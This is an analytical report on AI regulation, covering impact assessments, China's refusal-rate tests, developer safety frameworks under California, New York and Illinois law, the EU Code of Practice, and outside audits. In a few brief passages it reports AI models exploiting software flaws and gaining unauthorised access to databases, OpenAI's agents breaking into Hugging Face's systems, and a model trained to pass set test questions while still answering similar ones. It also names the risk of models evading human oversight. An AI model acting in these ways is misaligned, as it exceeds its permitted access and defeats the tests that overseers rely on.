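The 2026 amendment also reduces paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps". They can use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce, for their technical documentation. The requirements for the AI system itself stay the same, so a five-person vendor has to reach the same standard of accuracy as a multinational.

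### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

A vendor cannot know how every customer will use its tool. Article 27 of the Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This requirement applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

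The hospital would describe how it plans to use the tool and how often, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they might suffer. It would also set out who will oversee the tool and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

Article 27 sets no standard that an assessment must meet to pass. A deployer that identifies a serious risk must describe how it will respond, but the authority does not have to approve that plan before the system goes into use. The assessment may still change the deployer's behaviour. For example, a manager who has to write down how rejected applicants can complain may notice that applicants have no way to complain.

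The 2026 amendment is meant to avoid duplicate work by letting a deployer include or refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The Commission's AI Office must also develop a questionnaire, possibly as an automated tool. These measures will save time, but a privacy assessment may barely cover other rights, such as an applicant's right to equal treatment, and a deployer that mostly copies from one could overlook them.

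### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Government of Canada (2025) requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. The department remains responsible for the impact assessment even when it buys the software from a company.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of those points and questions about the effects on people and the environment for 52, while the type of decision accounts for only 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, checking data quality and providing a way to appeal.

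The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, place the project in one of four levels. The government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level, including these:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who can make the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert source | The system |
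| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert source | A person must make the final decision |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two expert sources | A person must make the final decision |

Other duties apply at every level, such as consulting the department's lawyers, monitoring results and offering people a way to challenge decisions.

A department that scores at least 80% of the available mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims scores 93 of the 169 risk points, which is 55% and puts it in Level III. To earn the deduction, the department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points. If it has them, the calculation is:

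55% × (1 − 0.15) = 46.75%, or about 47%.

The project falls to Level II. (The rule takes off 15% of the score, not 15 percentage points, which would have left 40%.) At Level II the software can make the final decision on each claim, while at Level III a person would have had to make it. A single mitigation point could determine which of these applies, because with 61 points the department would have had no deduction.

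The deduction can move a project from Level III to Level II only if its risk score is below about 59%, and most scores are not that close to a boundary. But the officials who fill in the form can see the boundaries. A department with 60 mitigation points has a strong reason to find two more, and the easiest way to get them may be to write another document.

A more serious weakness is the instruction to select the lowest-scoring option when the department does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk, ignorance lowers the score. A department that has never found out whether its system disadvantages disabled people could end up with a lower impact level than one that investigated and found a problem. Choosing the highest-risk option for unknown answers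 would remove that advantage.

The timetable is better designed. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the system is still easy to change, and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what it built. It publishes the final results and must update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

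The Government of Canada, for example, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance work. The assessment, which used an earlier set of questions, gave the tool a risk score of 30 points and a mitigation score of 29, with no deduction. This placed the tool in Level I, so it needed no peer review and no notice to claimants. The 20-page document gives the answers behind this result, but checking whether they are true would require access to the system.

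### China's numerical tests

China has gone furthest in replacing judgement with numerical criteria. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed tests in February 2024. A national standard based on them, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but providers use it to prepare their filings.

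The 2024 document set these minimum samples and pass marks:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
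| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything. The document also listed 31 risks that the tests had to cover. The first group concerned "core socialist values" and included content that incites people to overthrow the government. Others included discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. Much of the assessment is therefore a test of political censorship, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is safe as the EU or the American states use the word.

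A provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it does its own, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, have to sign the report. The provider then files the report and its question banks through the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also ask models their own questions during the review. The Chinese system is stricter than EU internal control because the regulator sees the evidence and can refuse the filing before the public gets access to the model.

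Pass marks make results easy to compare, but a provider that writes its own questions still controls how hard the test is. It can also pass by chance, especially if it takes the test repeatedly. Suppose a model would answer 89% of all relevant questions acceptably, just under the 90% pass mark. On a random sample of 1,000 questions, it would average 890 acceptable answers, typically varying by about 10, so it would reach 900 about one time in six. A provider that drew five fresh samples and filed only the best result would have roughly a 60% chance of passing. The officials' own questions guard against both problems because the provider does not choose them.

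### California and Colorado

The California Privacy Protection Agency requires risk assessments under rules that took effect in January 2026. The rules cover businesses that are subject to the state's consumer privacy law and use personal data in certain risky ways, such as making significant decisions about people with automated technology. An employer would have to do an assessment if software fully or substantially replaced human judgement in hiring. The employer would weigh the benefits against the risks to applicants' privacy and describe its safeguards.

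For activities that began before 2026 and continue, businesses must complete an assessment by 31 December 2027. By 1 April 2028 they must send the agency summary information about the assessments they did in 2026 and 2027, and an executive must attest to it under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can demand a full report, which the business must supply within 30 days, but most reports will probably stay in company files. Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

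Colorado's first AI act would have required a deployer to analyse whether a high-risk system created a known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, record the data and performance measures it used, and explain how it would monitor the system. The 2026 replacement will require an employer to tell rejected applicants about the software's role, but will not require the employer to investigate whether the software treats them fairly.

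### Can a company assess itself honestly?

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that the assessor has a conflict of interest. A vendor that fails its own hiring tool loses sales, and the employee who signs the declaration usually works for the managers who want to launch the product. Either can bias the result without lying, by choosing a lenient measure of fairness, testing on the applicants for whom the tool works best, or ending the tests after the first reassuring result.

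The usual defence of self-assessment is that insiders know most about the system. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst agreed that impact assessment has to rely on expertise and information that only the system's creators have, so companies will inevitably have some discretion. He also warned that their incentives and ways of working could undermine a scheme that depends on good faith. Regulators need the company's knowledge, but they should expect the company to interpret vague duties in ways that suit its business.

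The reply is also weaker for AI than for most products, because the company doing the assessment may not have built the model. For example, an employer that becomes a provider by turning a general-purpose AI system into a hiring tool must document a system that another company designed. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer could state this in its terms of service, and the employer would then be legally responsible without having inside knowledge of the system.

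A better argument for self-assessment is that a signed file creates evidence. Suppose an applicant complains and the authority obtains the vendor's file. If it records the five-place gap between women and men, the vendor cannot say it did not know. If it contains no test for sex discrimination, the vendor will find that omission hard to defend. Without the duty to keep a file, the authority would have to reconstruct the vendor's decisions from old emails and the memories of staff who may have left. The file only helps if somebody asks for it, though, and a vendor that considers an inspection unlikely has less reason to write it carefully.

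Timing also affects what an assessment can achieve. If a vendor discovers a week before launch that its training data contained few older applicants, it may have to collect new data and retrain the model to fix the problem. Writing a paragraph that explains why the gap is acceptable takes much less work. The EU Act requires risk management throughout development, which should reveal such problems earlier, but a provider can leave its conformity assessment until just before the product goes on the market. Canada addresses this more directly by requiring answers to the questions at the start of the design phase.

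An assessment can also turn into paperwork if it checks only whether a company has the right procedures. Many questions in the UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations that develop or use AI, take the form "do you have a process", to be answered "yes" or "no". A company could truthfully report that it has an AI policy, monitors its systems and reviews its fairness procedures twice a year while its hiring tool kept ranking older applicants too low. The questionnaire could help a small company get organised, but a law that relied on it would produce little information about the company's products.

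Publication lets people outside the organisation notice such gaps. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the officials who run Canada's questionnaire call it a work in progress. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Forum's researchers also interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how software influences decisions about his clients. A lawyer for a rejected job applicant in the EU will find this harder, because normally only the authorities can see the vendor's technical file.

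## Safety frameworks written by developers and binding on them

California, New York and Illinois let the largest AI developers write their own safety rules. Each law lists the topics the rules must cover, the developer decides what to promise on each topic, and the state can penalise the developer for breaking those promises. The EU has a similar arrangement for the most advanced general-purpose models, but its instructions are more detailed and its regulator sees the rules in full.

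### Regulating the plan

A regulator worried that a language model might help someone build a weapon could order every developer to install a particular filter, or set a maximum share of dangerous questions that a model may answer. It could also require each developer to work out how people might misuse its model, plan how to prevent this, and keep records of following the plan. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave this last approach its name and argued that it can work well when firms differ a lot and the regulator has trouble measuring the results it cares about.

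Frontier AI fits this description because developers train and release their models in different ways, and a regulator cannot judge safety by counting catastrophes. A dangerous model may cause none for years. Having developers write their own safety frameworks also leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks. Coglianese and Lazer expected managers to follow rules more willingly if their own company had written them.

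American meat plants already work under safety plans that they write themselves and must follow. Government inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which do not reveal most microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told each plant to map its production process, find the points where it could control a hazard, and set a limit at each one. A sausage maker might decide that the centre of every sausage must reach 70°C. It then has to monitor the temperature, correct any failure and keep records. Inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, examine the records and take their own samples.

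A plant can also break the meat rules by shipping contaminated food, even if it followed its plan perfectly. The state AI laws have no equivalent. A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has met its framework duties, however dangerous its model is. (It might still lose a lawsuit under other laws if the model hurt someone.)

Coglianese and Lazer warned that management-based regulation needs much more government involvement than other kinds, partly because people disagree about what good management is. A developer can exploit that disagreement by making vague promises. The state can penalise it for skipping a named test that it promised to run before every release, but will struggle to prove that it broke a promise to test "as appropriate". Its lawyers therefore have good reason to advise it to promise as little as possible, and a law that makes voluntary promises binding could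 make them vaguer.

### California's requirements

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and applying thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
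3. reducing the risks that its assessments find;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
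8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that the company carries out all of this;
10. managing risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The act does not say how the developer should approach any of these. Suppose the developer with $600 million in revenue decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it correctly answers 60% of a set of expert questions about biological weapons. It could have chosen 90%, or a threshold that does not depend on a test score. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could satisfy the fifth item by stating that it does not use third parties.

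The developer publishes the framework on its website. It may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. The act does not give the state routine access to that text.

The developer must then review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It does not need permission for the change or have to announce it beforehand.

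The act does not specify which version of a framework binds a developer between changing it and publishing the change. Suppose a developer's new model scores 63% on 1 March, above its threshold of 60%, and the extra safeguards are not ready. The company raises the threshold to 70% on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March, and publishes the new framework with a justification on 1 April. Whether the release broke the framework depends on which version applied on 3 March. The developer's transparency report on the model, due by the day of release, has to summarise the risk assessments and their results, so the developer could not easily hide what had happened. A rule that a change takes effect only when the developer publishes it would remove the doubt.

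Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer writes to the office to specify "another reasonable schedule". The act does not require the office's agreement.

Finally, the act bans materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, and statements by large ones about whether they follow their frameworks. It applies beyond the documents that the act requires, so it would seem to cover an executive who tells a conference that every model passed the company's weapons tests when one had failed. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban is probably the most useful part of the law for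 outsiders, because it gives them some reason to believe what a developer publishes. But it works only on claims definite enough to be false, and a claim such as "We take biological risk seriously" would be very hard to disprove.

### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois list the same ten matters as California and copied most of its text, including the yearly review and the 30-day rule. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The table uses the amended text from the New York State Senate for New York and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* for Illinois.

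| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the developer must describe | How it "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic | How it approaches each topic |
| Who decides if internal-use summaries come less often than every three months | Developer, by notifying the state | Developer and state must agree | Developer and state must agree |
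| Can an agency write rules on frameworks? | No | Yes | No, but it can recommend changes to the law |
| Outside audit of compliance with the framework duties | No | No | Every year |

New York's phrase "in detail" could matter a great deal. California might accept a one-paragraph account of how a developer sets its thresholds, while the office in New York's Department of Financial Services could reject it or write a rule specifying what an account must contain. Most developers will presumably publish one framework for the whole country, so the strictest state would then set the level of detail for all three states. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the amount of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

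### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but gives little detail on how. The *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, provides that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the text reproduced in an unofficial online edition by one of its drafters (Zacherl, 2025).

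The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk, the company's framework must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must say what safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. California's law also requires thresholds, but they need not be measurable, and it does not require forecasts.

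Signatories must also leave a safety margin. Suppose a developer puts a tier at 60% on its weapons test and a new model scores 52%. The developer's engineers think that better prompting could have raised the score by 5 points, and that improvements after release might add another 6. Then

52 + 5 + 6 = 63,

so a cautious developer would treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires the margin to reflect uncertainties like these but leaves its size to the company.

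A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The state laws lack this constraint, though the company still writes and applies the test of what is acceptable.

The regulator gets plenty of material for questioning that decision. Within five business days of confirming its framework, the company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. At least every 12 months after the model goes on sale, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and record every failure to follow it, with the reasons. Before placing a model on the market, it must also write a model report for the AI Office. The report has to justify the decision to proceed, describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification, and give all the evaluation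 results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples are a good idea because a developer can report a reassuring average from a badly designed test, and a reader who sees the model's actual answers may notice the problem. The public gets much less, because signatories only have to publish summaries of these documents, and only "as necessary".

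### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Independent evaluators, in addition to the company's own staff, must test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. Under one of these, the company can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have been through the full assessment. The company must also know it well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It also must not introduce a materially different way for the harm to happen or have any known feature likely to make the risk materially worse.

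Because the exemption applies to each risk separately, a developer might have to bring in outsiders to test a new model's hacking skills but not its weapons knowledge. The minor increases it allows could also add up. If a company could use each exempt model as the reference for the next, a score could rise by two percentage points with each release, going from 50% to 60% after five releases without an outside test. The Code requires a reference model released after July 2025 to have completed the full assessment, but it is less clear whether a model that skipped outside testing under this exemption counts as having done so.

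The other exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators need secure systems and expertise in the particular risk, so there may be few of them for subjects like nuclear weapons, and a company in a hurry might prefer not to find one.

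### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) also lists Anthropic as a signatory. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Many signatories are small firms to which the safety chapter does not apply, because it covers only the few companies with the most advanced models.

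A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the Act. Meta would have to show in some other way that any models it has with systemic risk comply, and the Commission would have no agreed document to hold it to. The Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

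### What makes a promise checkable

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a partly checkable promise about what the company would do if a rival released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its own requirements, but only if it had rigorously confirmed the facts, publicly acknowledged the change, kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judged that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

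An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could check the public acknowledgement by comparing the safeguards in use with those the company had announced. Comparing OpenAI's safeguards with the rival's is harder, because the rival will keep some of its safeguards secret. The condition about overall risk is almost impossible to check, because "meaningfully" has no defined measure and OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Even an auditor who saw every internal document could confirm only that someone at the company had made that judgement.

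In a stricter version, OpenAI might promise not to release a model if testers can get dangerous answers to more than 2 of 100 set questions, to have a named outside laboratory run the test, and to publish the result before the release. An auditor could easily tell whether the company had kept those promises. But 2 in 100 may be the wrong limit, and a company can train a model to refuse the set questions while it still answers similar ones. Because precise promises are easier both to enforce and to game, a good framework probably needs precise commitments about who tests, when and what they publish, and more general ones about what the testers look for.

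### Comparing the frameworks

California's legislature found in 2025 that publishing frameworks was already normal among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared leading AI companies' public documents with the safety measures in the third draft of the Code. For each measure, it collected passages in which companies described a relevant commitment or practice.

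This helps show whether the Code's demands were realistic, since a company can hardly call a measure unworkable if its competitors say they already use it. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a matching passage shows only that a company has described a practice, perhaps vaguely, and the company may not follow it. The final Code also differs from the draft.

Frameworks should become easier to compare as companies write them for the same laws. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the evaluation group METR, provides sample wording and blanks for companies to fill in. It draws mainly on the EU chapter, but METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code and does not necessarily reflect METR's idea of a good framework. A common layout would help readers compare two companies' weapons thresholds, for example, but it would also let a company copy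 most of its framework from someone else, which defeats the purpose of making it think through its own risks.

### Can a company simply weaken its rules?

Developers have loosened their safety policies several times. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied its stricter level of protection to a model, it narrowed the security standard for that level to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a better-known promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping would not help if competitors continued. OpenAI's policy includes the same reasoning in its clause about rivals.

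SB 53 would not have prevented any of these changes. The law was in force by February 2026, but Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with it and described its older policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore make its most ambitious promises in a voluntary document and include only more modest ones in the document the law requires it to follow. The law's ban on misleading statements covers both documents, but it would not stop a company from openly changing its promises.

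The usual reply is that fixed rules would be worse because they would be out of date within months. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, call fixed barriers for AI unrealistic because AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to set fixed paths for it. Events since then support them. According to the Carnegie report, in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, both of which had been hypothetical risks. A test written into the law in 2025 would probably have missed some of this. Official standards have not kept up any better, as the EU's long wait for its high-risk standards shows.

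That is a strong argument for letting companies change their tests and safeguards, but not for letting them lower the level of protection whenever they like. A regulator can allow one without the other, as the Code does. Its security appendix lists specific measures, such as encrypting model weights to a stated strength when moving them, and signatories may replace any of these with a measure that achieves the same objective. Signatories must also keep their frameworks at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as beyond best practice, so improvements elsewhere in the industry should raise what each company has to do. The phrase is vague, and a company might claim to meet it after cutting back alongside all its rivals. But a company that wants to weaken a safeguard at least has to explain to the AI Office why the weaker version is still good enough. In California it only has to publish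 a reason, whether or not the reason is good.

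## Mandatory outside audits

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance, meaning whether the developer did what its own framework promised. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that answers 60% of a set of biological-weapons questions. A compliance audit would check whether the developer ran the test and added the safeguards when it had promised to. An audit of adequacy would judge whether 60% is a sensible threshold and the safeguards are strong enough, and an audit of safety would investigate whether someone could still use the model to make a weapon. A developer can therefore pass a compliance audit with an inadequate framework, and even a framework that looks adequate may fail to make a model safe.

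### One audit in Illinois

If the developer had $600 million in revenue in 2027, it will be a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, when the audit duty begins. A company that first qualifies later gets 90 days. The act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

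The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not define the period it covers. A report on 2028 could appear late in 2029, after the developer had replaced every model the report covered.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, redactions and misleading statements. So if an executive told a conference that every model had passed its weapons tests, the auditor should check whether that was true. The audit does not have to cover the act's sections on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

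Most of the detail, including the 60% threshold, comes from the developer's own framework. If the developer had promised only to test models "as appropriate", the auditor would have almost nothing to compare the evidence with.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published under the act, but it can impose security rules. To check the promise about weapons tests, the auditor would want the test logs, the release dates and a record of when engineers switched on the safeguards. The act does not require the auditor to repeat the weapons tests or run any other tests on a model.

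Auditors normally check a sample of records, and a small sample can miss failures. Suppose the framework requires a senior manager to approve every change to a model's safeguards, and the developer made 200 changes in a year, 10 of them without approval. An auditor who picked 20 changes at random would miss all 10 failures about one time in three. With a sample of 60, that would happen about one time in 40. The act leaves the sample size to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

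The auditor then writes a report, which must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power;
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
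- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act does not define "substantially" or "material". Suppose the developer released four models in 2028 and tested three before release and the fourth nine days after. The fourth model scored 41%, well below the threshold. One auditor might call the late test a material deviation because the public used an untested model for nine days. Another might treat it as a late filing that did no harm. Both could still conclude that the developer had substantially complied.

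### What the public and the state receive

If the developer receives the report on 1 March 2029, it has until 31 March to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, on the same grounds as for its framework, and must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

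State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act gives them access only "with redactions", so they ordinarily see no more of it than the public does. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests. The two clauses are compatible if the exemption covers copies that officials obtain in some other way, for example as evidence in a lawsuit.

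Letting the developer redact the report weakens the audit, because officials cannot easily tell whether a redacted paragraph contains a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The developer has to justify each redaction, but it makes the redactions after the auditor has signed the report, so the next year's audit would probably be the first independent check on them.

A developer does not break the law merely by receiving a bad audit report. The report could still lead to a penalty, because the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework and could use the audit to find such failures.

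### Why the Illinois audit stops short of safety

The assessment of internal controls comes closest to judging adequacy. An auditor could report that the manager responsible for weapons tests has no power to delay a release, which is a serious weakness even if nobody has broken a rule. But the act requires recommendations only for improving compliance. An auditor who thought the threshold should be 40% instead of 60% would not have to say so, and might hesitate to volunteer it to a paying client.

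This limit is defensible because compliance is the easiest of the three questions to answer with evidence, and two competent auditors should usually reach similar conclusions about it. Experts disagree much more about which thresholds are sensible. Compliance audits also make the rest of the law more useful, because without them outsiders have to trust that a developer follows its framework. However, customers and politicians may take "substantially complied" to mean "safe".

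### Continuing judgement in the FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add an assessment of adequacy for the biggest companies. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House in July as H.R. 9925. The bill would require two kinds of outside assessment.

A requirement worded largely like the Illinois one would impose a yearly compliance audit on developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The developer with $600 million in revenue would be covered if it had spent enough. The audit would cover only compliance with the framework, whereas the Illinois audit also covers transparency reports and public statements.

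"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It would have to consider internal use of models as well as public releases.

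The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $2 billion in benefits and could contribute to an incident that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the incident is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is

$1 trillion × 0.0001 = $100 million,

and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. An IVO would struggle to tell these two probabilities apart, since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even though the people who benefit may not be the people at risk.

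The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the department would see the findings before the developer could negotiate over them. If the report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to explain to the IVO how it was responding to any recommended corrections. Within seven days of receiving that explanation, the IVO would have to give its opinion on whether the response was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the department a summary that included this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

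An IVO would have to report within seven days if it discovered that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. This is a big improvement on a yearly audit because a developer can change a model or its safeguards at any time. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

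The IVO's power is less clear for less urgent problems. The bill requires the developer to respond to recommendations but does not directly order it to carry them out. It leaves the department to specify in regulations when corrective action is mandatory. Without strong regulations, a developer could publish its disagreement with the IVO and leave the problem uncorrected.

Officials would have access to unredacted IVO reports. The bill is less consistent about the yearly compliance audits. One clause, copied from Illinois, gives officials access to a redacted report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the department an unredacted copy. Congress would need to reconcile the two clauses.

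The bill followed the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody had formally introduced that draft by December. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

### Bills in New York and California

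New York's bill S10373, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would add a yearly audit to the RAISE Act. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) is also mainly about compliance, but it corrects several weaknesses of the Illinois version. The auditor, which the bill calls a "third party verifier", would have to report:

- any instances of non-compliance with the framework, with no exception for minor ones;
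- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can properly assess compliance;
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful;
- whether its statements to the public or officials about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the audit's findings.

The second item is especially useful. If a framework promised tests "as appropriate", the Illinois auditor might find no deviation, while the New York auditor would have to point out the vagueness. The developer could ignore the criticism, but New York's regulator can write rules on frameworks and could use the report to decide what to require.

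The auditor, rather than the developer, would also publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report. The attorney general and the state's AI office could inspect the unredacted report on request. From 2029, developers could use only auditors accredited by that office. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so the bill will have to be reintroduced in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

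California's Assembly Bill 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would go beyond periodic audits. According to her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Similarly, government examiners work continuously at the largest American banks. An evaluator inside the company could notice a rushed decision that an auditor arriving months later might see only as a neat written justification.

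The bill would also change what auditors check. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treats AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would lower the current law's threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.

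The definitions matter because an auditor can only check compliance with duties that exist. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether the incident met current law's threshold for reporting to the state. If it did not, an auditor could have found OpenAI compliant even after it had lost control of its agents. Legislators can start moving the bill forward in January 2027.

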